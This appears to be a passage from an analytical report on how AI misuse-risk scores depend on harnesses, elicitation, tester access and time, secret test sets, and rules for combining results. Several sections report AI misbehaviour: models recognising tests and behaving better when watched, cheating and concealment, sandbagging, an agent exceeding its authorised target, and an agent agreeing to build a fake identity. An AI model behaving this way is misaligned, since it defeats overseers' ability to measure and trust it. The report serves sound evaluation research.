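The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort levels. With effort held at max, the gap is 36 points, and at low effort it is more than 80. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. Reasoning effort makes almost no difference on the Provider Adapter. It matters a great deal on the Standard harness, but more effort doesn't always raise the score, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low. A standard that fixed the effort level but not the harness would therefore still allow a model's score to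 vary widely.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize values a minimal interface that treats all developers alike, and now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

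OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its argument seems the better one for a misuse score, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best, and a low score from a poor harness would be falsely reassuring. Labeling each score with its harness matters just as much. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's score is about eight times Sol's, still a very large improvement, but the published comparison made it look like nearly thirteen times.

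### The other settings

A standard can't simply require identical settings for every model. The best guidance on this is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* recommends always grading answers in the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each one can do, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

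For a capability score, testing every model "the same way" has to mean using the same amount of elicitation, which is the effort put into getting a model's best performance. A standard could give testers a fixed number of hours and tokens to tune their setup for each model. Equal effort won't always be equally productive, because testers know some models better than others. Developers can also help testers, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness, and a model whose developer provides no such help starts at a disadvantage.

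If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests splitting the questions into three groups: a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the score.

The cost is precision. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

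$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A fifth of the 322 questions in SecureBio's virology test is about 64. For a model that gets 56% right, the margin of error is about 12 points on 64 questions and 5 on the full set. Both are larger than the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share for very large tests, but the dangerous-capability tests in system cards are often small.

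A model's name doesn't fully identify what the testers ran. Companies that host the same model may run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context window, which the network warns can materially change its capabilities. Testers should therefore record the exact version, the provider and the code they used. The network also suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This will catch broken setups, but it could make the result less independent, because testers who look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer will end up agreeing with the developer too often.

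It can be just as hard to tell which safeguards were on during a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. It reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards" and Astra in 0%, but the comparison doesn't include the safeguards condition for Astra. If Astra had its safeguards on, some of the improvement could come from them and not from the model. A standard should require one result with the safeguards off and another with them on, in a named deployment configuration.

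The number of attempts matters as much for capability as for jailbreaks. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt scores 20% averaged over attempts, but 89% if testers count the task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds. Which score to use depends on the threat. A hacker can check at once whether an exploit works and try again, so the best of ten is a fair measure. For someone with one chance to use scarce laboratory materials, the average is a better measure.

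A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, also depends on how it is defined. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve 100% of its environments. On each level, it compares a model with the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. Using logs of the public games, OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the scale used for models. "Human level" on one test can therefore mean 100% or about half of that. On the virology test, Anthropic and OpenAI also set their marks at different levels of expert performance. A standard needs one group of people, with a stated time limit and set of tools, and every developer should use that group's results.

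### What the safety institutes found

Government institutes have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn about testing methods. The pilot, in late 2024, is the most direct test of whether different testers get the same score. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives scores of 96.4 for the US, 94.8 for the UK and 96.2 for Singapore. Singapore's score was 89.9 before an update.

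These scores are close, but GSM8K is about as easy to standardise as a test can be, because each problem has one correct answer and a model has no reason to refuse it. Even so, one institute's original figure was about six points below the others. The remaining gap is also larger than it looks, because the UK's error rate of 5.2% was more than two-fifths higher than the US's 3.6%. The institutes also found that choices about the development questions, which testers use to prepare their setup, changed the results.

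The second exercise covered several languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human language experts checked the automated grading and found errors in it.

The third was much larger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level puzzles and Intercode has 79 easier ones. The institutes started with ten attempts per puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then varied one setting at a time.

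Most of the settings made little difference. In the main statistical analysis, neither new prompts nor the removal of a single tool had a significant effect. When the testers took away the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python from the command line. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes because it tended to repeat itself. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was the exception. In the detailed results, raising it hurt Model E's performance and barely affected Model F's, but the report's closing list of findings reverses the two models. The choice of puzzles mattered more than any setting. With its standard prompt, Model E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench.

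These findings seem to contradict the ARC-AGI-3 case, probably because the models were very different. More tokens or a better memory won't help a model that lacks the ability to solve a puzzle, but a poor harness can hold back a model that could solve it. Seah and colleagues warn that low token limits might understate the abilities of more capable models. It is safest to assume that testers have to measure the effect of each setting again for every generation of models. The institutes recommend trying a range of settings on a few representative tasks before the full run, and setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping.

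The exercise also found faults in the tests. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of a broken environment, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The faults didn't cause every failure in which they appeared, because the models could often have found another route. But they could easily have distorted the comparison, since they appeared about three times as often in Model F's failures as in Model E's.

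Another part of the exercise tested agents on fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two language models graded the agents, and people labelled the same runs. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two automated judges disagreed with the human labels about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. The people also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A standard needs to use the same judge for every model, but with this much disagreement, testers would also need to check a sample by hand for each model and language.

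The institutes have since agreed on much of their testing method, starting with a preliminary consensus at a December 2025 meeting hosted by the US member, CAISI (2026). But the network's guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out safeguard testing, propensity, studies of human uplift and most issues specific to agents. A biological misuse score would need at least the safeguard tests, and a hacking score would need nearly everything the guidance leaves out.

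### Reporting the conditions

Readers can't tell whether two developers used the same settings unless both publish them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what a system card should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has six parts:

- **Threat:** the capability and threat that the test is relevant to, the results that would rule the danger in or out, and an example question.
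- **Test and grading:** the number and type of questions, how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria, and how well graders agreed. For an automated grader, the card should name the underlying model and state whether anyone compared it with people.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get the best performance.
- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.
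- **Baseline:** who the human participants were, how the developer recruited them and how they did, or why a human comparison wasn't feasible.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would show it to be wrong, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements.

McCaslin and colleagues found that system cards often fell short of this by omitting basic details of method. One of their examples is OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI tested o3 on ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory procedures, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. This probably improved the test, but outsiders can't follow such a change unless the developer documents it well.

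The 2026 system cards do better on at least some items on the list. OpenAI's card for Astra gives the number of virology questions, the marking rule, the size of the expert group and the score if refusals count as correct. Anthropic published results from both its old and new testing software, the kind of alternative condition STREAM asks for. The cards are less convincing on what would rule a danger in or out, since passing either company's threshold on the virology test doesn't decide the question.

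STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so two developers could follow it fully and still run their tests on entirely different harnesses. Some details would help an attacker if published, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing its statement in the card. They accept that outsiders may still be unable to reproduce a result if the developer used a private model version or private software.

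### Models that recognise a test

Fixing the settings doesn't remove the problem of evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate at which a model expressed this awareness in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run.

A simple example shows why this matters. Let *r* be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and *a* the share of test cases that it recognises as tests. If it always behaves well in the cases it recognises, the rate that testers measure is

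$$m = r(1-a)$$

If *r* is 10%, the measured rate is 9.8% when the model recognises 2% of cases and 7.9% when it recognises 20.6%. If it recognised 95%, the measured rate would be 0.5%, making the model look twenty times safer than it is. Testers could correct for this if they knew *a*, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the network describes measuring unstated awareness as an open line of research. A measured rate of 0.5% could therefore come from a very safe model or from one that misbehaves in a tenth of real cases.

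The bias can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats a task as having no real consequences might comply with a request it would refuse in real life. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found an agent that agreed to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation and urging responsible use. They noticed at least seven cases of such simulation awareness in English across the two models.

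METR saw substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Sol also cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A good propensity score is therefore hard to interpret. On OpenAI's test of staying within scope, where lower is better, Astra scored 0% and Sol scored 48%. Astra may be safer, or it may be better at spotting this kind of test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

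Realistic tasks and tools make a model less likely to recognize a test, and testers can report how often it mentions being tested, but neither solves the problem. METR thinks that outsiders can't rule out better evasion with an ordinary test before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Tests that leak, saturate and change

Even a good test can become less reliable over time, because its questions may leak into training data, and a model that has seen them will score higher than it would on new ones. A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, but each run on a hosted model reveals them to the model's developer. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the questions for errors such as a wrong file name in a puzzle. A reasonable compromise would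 be to use secret questions for a limited period, then retire them and publish the harmless ones.

A test is saturated when strong models score so high that it no longer separates them. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, so the test can barely distinguish no reasoning from maximum reasoning. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a fixed threshold, but it can't rank the models above that threshold. A test can also be too hard to separate models. Models E and F both failed most of Cybench, so the institutes learned little from it about the difference between them.

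A standard would therefore have to replace its questions regularly, and scores on the new version would not be comparable with scores on the old one. Testers can get around this with reference models, which they rerun in every round. If the weights and settings of a reference model haven't changed but its score on the same questions has moved by more than chance would explain, something in the software or grading must be different. Reference models can also link two versions of a test. Suppose testers have these scores:

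| | Old version | New, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model 1 | 40 | 25 |
| Reference model 2 | 64 | 41 |
| New model | not run | 53 |

A reader who saw only 64 and 53 might think that the new model was weaker than reference model 2. But a difference of 16 points between the reference models on the new version corresponds to 24 on the old one, so each new point is worth 1.5 old points. The line through both reference models is

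$$\text{old score} = 2.5 + 1.5 \times \text{new score}$$

This puts the new model at 82 on the old scale, well above both.

A small error in a reference model's score can cause a larger error in the result. If reference model 2 had scored 43 on the new version instead of 41, the same calculation would put the new model at 77, so an error of two points becomes an error of almost five. This happens because the new model lies outside the range of the reference models, as new frontier models often will. The method also assumes that both versions measure the same thing, which a third reference model can help to check. If that model scored 52 on the old version, it should score about 33 on the new one. A score of 45 would suggest that the new questions measure a different skill, in which case no single formula would work for every model.

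Anthropic's change of software for the virology test shows how badly this conversion can fail with real scores. The change reversed the order of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so a line through their scores slopes downwards, and a better score with the new software would convert to a worse score with the old. The two models are too close together, and chance differences between their scores outweigh the real difference. A standard would need several reference models, some weak and some strong, with enough runs of each to keep the noise small. Statistical models that combine many tests into a capability index use a similar idea with far more data.

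Open-weight models make the best reference models, because anyone can keep a copy and rerun it years later, while a developer can withdraw or alter a hosted one. An old copy also can't have learned questions written after its release. If newer models beat it by a wide margin on the old public questions but hardly at all on new secret ones, a likely explanation is that the old questions leaked into the newer models' training data. But the strongest models are usually hosted, so open-weight reference models may not cover the top of the scale.

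Linking is even harder for safeguard scores. A hosted model's filters can change from week to week, and a developer may fix the weaknesses that the last tests found. An open-weight model would stay the same, but it has no outside filters or account monitoring, so it can't substitute for a hosted product. Testers could run both the old and new attacks on the current product, but once a developer has blocked the old attacks, a perfect score on them wouldn't predict how the product will do against the next set.

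## Access and time for outside testers

An outside tester needs access to run last year's attacks on today's product or a new set of questions on an old model. For hosted models, the developer provides that access, and developers vary in how much they allow. Outside testers have often had only a few days with a new model, although the guidance recommends four weeks. This limits what they can find and affects which models look dangerous.

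### What each score requires

FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that an ordinary account is nearly enough to score safeguards as users encounter them. But testers have to keep that account, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

To score capability, testers need a helpful-only version of the model with the outside filters switched off. Propensity is the most demanding of the three to score, because testers want to know why a model did something as well as what it did. They need its raw reasoning, some account of what its training rewarded, and preferably access to the models the company uses internally.

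Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort these needs into three access levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level covers what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have.

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release, including a helpful-only version; switch filters off; read its raw reasoning | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well the filters perform, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
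| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model, change how it samples words, and see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the methods behind the internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and test the filters separately | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

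Even AL1 gives far more access than a paying customer gets. It covers the basic needs of a capability score, but AL2 would make the score more reliable, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. AL3 matters most for measuring propensity. A model's internal activity may show that it is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The evidence for this comes from open models, since no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed one when Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

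They think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach, and there are precedents for parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores and lists of known weaknesses. But a developer may give testers plenty of information and too little time, and a label such as "AL2" might not show this. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a tester who can only send queries may never find a hidden backdoor, even if they can read the whole training set. A standard should therefore report model access, information and time separately.

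METR has had some of the access that a propensity score needs. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised it, METR ran a pilot assessment of loss-of-control risk at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It had technical access to each company's models, reviewed non-public information about their alignment and the measures for controlling them, and wrote a private report for each company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the findings drew partly on what the companies said about their internal use of AI agents. This is much better evidence than an outsider could gather from a public account, but it is very hard to reproduce because a second tester would need the same four companies to share the same information.

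### How long testers get

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, also states that this much time is often necessary. According to the disclosure that NPR quotes, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its public release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received four.

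This was not unusual. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and they knew of no frontier developer that had allowed more than 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Four days can be enough to run an existing set of questions, as SecureBio did for Astra. But with three weeks or less, testers usually can't design a new test, build a harness for the particular model or repeat failed runs. Short windows therefore make a score depend more on the tests that testers already have, which are mostly question-and-answer tests. This probably affects hacking scores more than biology scores, because hacking scores depend so much on the harness.

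### What AEF-1 asks for

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND and the research nonprofit Transluce among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard.

In Adan and colleagues' summary of the conditions, evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. They should also have enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and the freedom to decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. Charnock and colleagues add that AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and fine-tuning access if ordinary users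 have it.

SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It asks for one snapshot of the model as close as possible to the deployed product, and another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received and says if they weren't enough. It takes funding for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

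Nearly all of these are promises by the evaluator. SecureBio asks for a version without safeguards, but the developer can say no. With Astra, the standard worked as a disclosure rule, since readers know that SecureBio had only four days, but it failed as a minimum requirement, since the assessment went ahead anyway. SecureBio could have refused to do the assessment, but that would have left the public with even less outside evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

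Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing. It also applies to one evaluation at a time. Access only has to be sufficient for that evaluation's own question, so two evaluations could both comply even if only one team read the model's raw reasoning. Compliance is a reason to trust each result somewhat more, but it doesn't make the two comparable.

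A standard also can't remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Adan and colleagues describe this as a pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize future access, which can exist even when nobody censors anything. Disclosing the incentive helps readers, but they can't tell from the disclosure whether the incentive changed a result.

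### Why developers set limits

Security is the strongest of the developers' reasons. A helpful-only version will assist with an attack if a dishonest evaluator asks it to, and a tester who studies the filters learns how to get past them. Grey-box access also lets someone with enough word probabilities work out parts of a model's architecture. These risks grow as models become more capable. When Astra reached the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly inside the company and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights. It would be odd to take those precautions and then give a version without safeguards to anyone who claimed to be an evaluator.

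The main reply is that testers can have deep access while the weights stay on the developer's servers, by fine-tuning the model or examining its internal activity through a programming interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also lists company-managed devices, vetting, activity logs and access limited to what the tester needs. These protections seem good enough for a small number of vetted organisations. But a developer that controls the testers' devices and notes can also see what they are finding, and too much control would undermine their independence.

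Trade secrets are harder to protect in this way. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another, and an activity log won't show it. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements and separating certain duties, as auditors in other industries do. A shared score makes this problem worse because it works best if the same few teams test every developer.

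Four weeks of outside testing is a long delay to a release in a competitive market, and company staff have to supervise the evaluators. The model may also change during those weeks, so evaluators could spend most of their time on a version that nobody will use. Agreed terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the company's work. Evaluators could also do the slow part of the testing on an early snapshot and repeat a small sample of tests on the final model, extending the sample if the results differ.

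Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A tester who sees only sampled answers needs about 84 of them to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points. Someone who can see the word probabilities can read off the 70% directly. This access saves less time with models that reason at length before answering, because the reasoning varies between runs, and it doesn't help much with long hacking tasks.

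The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says outside testing can complement and support a developer's internal assessment "where appropriate", a view that helps explain the present arrangements. This approach is reasonable for helping one company decide about one model, but a score that compares companies needs equal access, which this approach would not produce. Law might produce it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give the European Commission access to model weights and to whatever a developer's employees can access.

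### How unequal access distorts a comparison

Imagine two developers with identical models. The first gives testers a helpful-only version, which answers 60% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. The second offers only the public version, which refuses 30% of the questions at random. If testers mark refusals as wrong, the second model scores 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. It looks much less capable, though anyone who got past its refusals would get the same help. Real gaps could be larger, judging by how much refusals may have lowered Astra's score on the test of laboratory know-how.

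Time has a similar effect on safeguard scores. Suppose each productive day gives testers a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and they need two days to set up. The chance that they find at least one in a window of *d* days is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,d-2}$$

The chance of finding a jailbreak is about 10% in a four-day window and 60% in a 20-day one. Of two developers with equally weak safeguards, the one that allowed 20 days is six times as likely to have a jailbreak published. The 5% is invented and real days are not independent, but the comparison would still be biased against the developer that allowed more time.

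Giving outside testers more access and time can sometimes help a developer. Charnock and colleagues argue that better information and more time also reduce false alarms, because testers can rerun a suspicious result or learn that a setting explains it. For capability, this benefit is probably smaller than the effect of finding higher scores, because a capability score is the best performance testers can get, and extra effort can raise it but can't lower it.

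Differences in testers' access and time put open-weight developers at a particular disadvantage, because publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access to the model with no time limit. If testers fine-tune an open-weight model for a month and reach a hosted one only through its public interface, the open-weight model will look worse even if the two are equally capable. Part of the gap in residual risk is real, since attackers have the same access as the testers, but the gap in measured capability comes only from the difference in method.

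METR already labels each evaluation on its list as a "Partnership" or as having "No company involvement", the label it used for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. A standard could record access in more detail and rank only models that testers had examined with the same access. It could also test every model with only the access that all developers accept, which would work tolerably well for safeguards. For capability, that access may be just a public account, and the ranking would then mostly measure how often models refuse.

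### When a result is missing

However good the rules are, some developers will decline a test and some tests will run out of time. Whoever computes the score then has to decide how to score the missing result, and that decision affects whether developers cooperate.

Leaving the score blank is the most honest choice, because nobody measured anything to report. But readers tend to take a blank as a good result, or at least a neutral one, and a developer that expects a bad result can get a blank by refusing the test.

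A worst-case score removes that temptation. Say 100 is the most dangerous score and four developers privately expect 20, 40, 60 and 80. If an untested model gets 100, all four do better by allowing the test. OpenAI's upper bound for refused questions applies the same idea on a small scale, and the resulting range on the virology test is still informative. But if the whole test is missing, the worst-case score shows only that nobody ran it. A small model that can't follow a basic protocol would get the same score as Astra. Developers who refused nothing can also be penalised. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, so some models will go untested because no team was free.

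The remaining option is to publish an estimate, flagged as such, perhaps based on the developer's previous model and on general benchmarks. This is useful in the week of a release, when a government may have to make a decision before the tests are finished. But if the scorer fills gaps with the average of the tested models, developers that expect worse scores have a reason to withdraw. The four developers above start with an average of 50, so the two that expect 60 and 80 withdraw. The average of the rest is then 30, so the developer that expects 40 withdraws too. Only the safest model is left, and all four end up with a score of 20. An estimate should therefore depend on what testers know about the model itself, and should err towards rating it as more dangerous. News coverage also sometimes drops flags, as The Next Web's launch coverage of Astra did with the harness labels.

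The best rule probably depends on why the result is missing. If a developer turned down a reasonable request, a clearly labelled worst-case score seems fair. If no tester was available, the score should stay blank, with an estimated range beside it that doesn't count towards any ranking. Scorers would therefore need a record of who caused each gap. For example, SecureBio's time with Astra shrank from five days to four, and a scorer would need to know who decided that before holding it against OpenAI.

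### Test questions that outsiders can't see

Outside testers with full access to a model may still lack access to the test, because some tests are dangerous to share. A few hundred good virology questions with their answers would be a useful troubleshooting guide for someone who intends harm. SecureBio withholds material on a set of topics that models should refuse, and material that advisers from universities, civil society and governments consider too dangerous. Hacking tests that involve unfixed software flaws pose the same problem, but they become much safer to publish once the maker has fixed the flaw and users have updated. Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so its questions may have to stay secret indefinitely.

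Secrecy also keeps developers from training their models for particular test questions. SecureBio reports only overall results and doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests. It keeps some questions entirely to itself and compares each model's results on these with its results on the rest, to see whether the rest have leaked. It also inserts canary strings, unique pieces of text that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere.

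The drawback is that hardly anyone can check the virology test's answers. Its all-or-nothing marking makes this more serious. If the answer key were wrong on 1% of the statements and a typical question had seven statements, about 7% of the questions, or 22 out of 322, would have at least one mistake in the key. A model that judged every statement correctly would fail all 22, and its score would understate what it knows. Nobody has shown that the real key has such errors. But testers found the faults in the institutes' hacking puzzles because they could compare the puzzles with records of what the models did, and few outsiders can do that for the virology test.

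Secrecy also limits what a repeat test can prove. If a second laboratory borrows SecureBio's questions and gets the same score, it has confirmed that both teams ran the test correctly, but any mistakes in the answer key will affect both results. In notes from a discussion of evaluation practice, UK AISI describes a tension between openness about methods and limiting the replication of dangerous capabilities, and does not settle how much evaluators should share.

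A few measures would recover some of the lost checking. A government institute could have its own virologists answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the key, and publish how often they disagreed with it. This would go further than the statement from an independent body that McCaslin and colleagues propose for system cards, because it would test the questions. The owner of a test could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions, a short code that doesn't reveal them but lets an auditor confirm later that nobody has changed them. The most convincing check would be for a second group of experts to write new questions to the same specification and see whether the models rank in the same order. It would also be the most expensive, because it needs another team of virologists qualified to write the questions and willing to keep them secret.

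## Combining several results into one number

If a second team of virologists wrote new questions and the models ranked in the same order, a regulator would have a capability score she could trust. To get one score for biological misuse, she would still have to combine it with the results of the safeguard tests. There are several ordinary ways to do this, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the one she chooses.

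### Two invented models

All the numbers in this example are invented. With its safeguards off, model A answers 90% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, and its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests. Model B answers 40% correctly and blocks 60%. Before combining the figures, testers have to make sure that a higher number means more danger on both measures, so they replace the share of requests blocked with the share that gets through, which is 5% for A and 40% for B.

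| Rule | Model A | Model B | Looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of capability and share getting through | 47.5 | 40 | A |
| Capability × share getting through, one attempt | 4.5 | 16 | B |
| The same product, twelve attempts | 41.4 | 39.9 | A |
| Worse of the two figures | 90 | 40 | A |
| Capability with safeguards removed | 90 | 40 | A |

Averaging assumes that strength on one measure makes up for weakness on the other at a fixed rate. In this example, one point of protection offsets one point of capability, whatever the model's starting scores. If A's safeguards improved until they blocked everything, its average would still be 45, above B's 40, even though nobody could get dangerous help from it. The Center for AI Safety's index, which averages six tests, also lets a good result on one test offset a bad result on another.

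Multiplying treats capability and safeguards as two steps an attacker must get through. Out of 100 dangerous requests to A, five get an answer, and on average 4.5 of those answers are correct. For B, 40 get an answer and 16 are correct. If either step is impossible, the product is zero, which matches how misuse of a hosted model works. The product also gives more credit than an average does for improving safeguards that are already strong. By OpenAI's figures, the share of severe biology prompts that got through fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra. With capability held constant, that change would lower an average by less than three points but divide a product by about 28.

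The product assumes that the requests that get through are typical, so it would overstate A's danger if the filters were better at catching correct answers than wrong ones. It also assumes that the attacker tries only once. Twelve independent attempts would give an attacker a 46% chance of getting at least one request past A's safeguards and a near certainty of getting one past B's. A would then look slightly riskier than B again, and the gap would widen with every further attempt.

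Taking the worst result means that good results can't compensate for a bad one. This suits cases where an attacker can choose between routes. If a model's safeguards hold in English but fail in another language, an attacker will use the other language. The rule fits A and B badly, because an attacker can't use a high capability that is behind perfect safeguards. It is also sensitive to chance. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly safe model has a 40% chance of at least one, so a model given more tests will tend to look worse.

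The last row of the table applies to an open-weight model, or to a hosted one after someone has stolen its weights. The safeguard figure no longer counts, and A is more than twice as capable as B.

### Choosing the weights

A weighted average lets testers decide how much each result counts. B scores 40 whatever the weights are, because both its results are 40. A's score ranges from 5, if only safeguards count, to 90, if only capability counts, and it exceeds B's when capability gets more than about 41% of the weight. Someone could therefore make either model look safer by choosing a reasonable-sounding weight.

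A weight is easier to defend if it refers to something in the world. Suppose that a share *p* of serious attackers can get round the safeguards completely, and that the rest make one attempt each. The scores are then

$$A = 90p + 4.5(1-p), \qquad B = 40p + 16(1-p)$$

and A is riskier if *p* is above about 19%. Nobody knows *p*, but people can bring evidence about theft and jailbreaks to an argument over it. There isn't much evidence to bring to an argument over whether capability deserves 50% or 40%.

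Real results can be just as sensitive to the rule. In Scale AI's Fortress results from 2025, where lower is better on both scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2. Claude ranks first on risk alone, but a plain average puts o1 first, at 13.4 against 17.9. Claude ranks first on a weighted average only if risk gets more than about 69% of the weight. If only the worse of each model's two scores counts, Claude and o1 are practically tied. Risk alone, the plain average and the worse score all put Gemini 2.5 Pro third and DeepSeek-R1 fourth, because their risk scores, 66.29 and 78.05, are so much higher.

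Some scoring systems at least publish their weights. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreak techniques out of 10 with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)$$

*V* is the share of vendors that the technique affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt it, and *F* the average fidelity of the output. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, transfers to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. A hypothetical technique that affects only one of five vendors and one of ten models, but transfers to every subject with 100% fidelity, scores 6.65. If 0DIN took 0.10 from the weight on vendors and split it equally between subjects and fidelity, the second technique would score higher than the first, 7.45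 to 7.08.

The sum also lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another when it shouldn't. On the formula alone, a technique that worked everywhere but produced almost worthless output would score about 7, more than the technique in 0DIN's own example.

An average can also weight some topics more heavily than others without anyone choosing the weights. Gray Swan (2026) reports that it developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. These 12 cover topics such as data protection, content safety and bias. A plain average of all 17 would give them about 70% of the weight, and chemical and biological misuse would hardly count.

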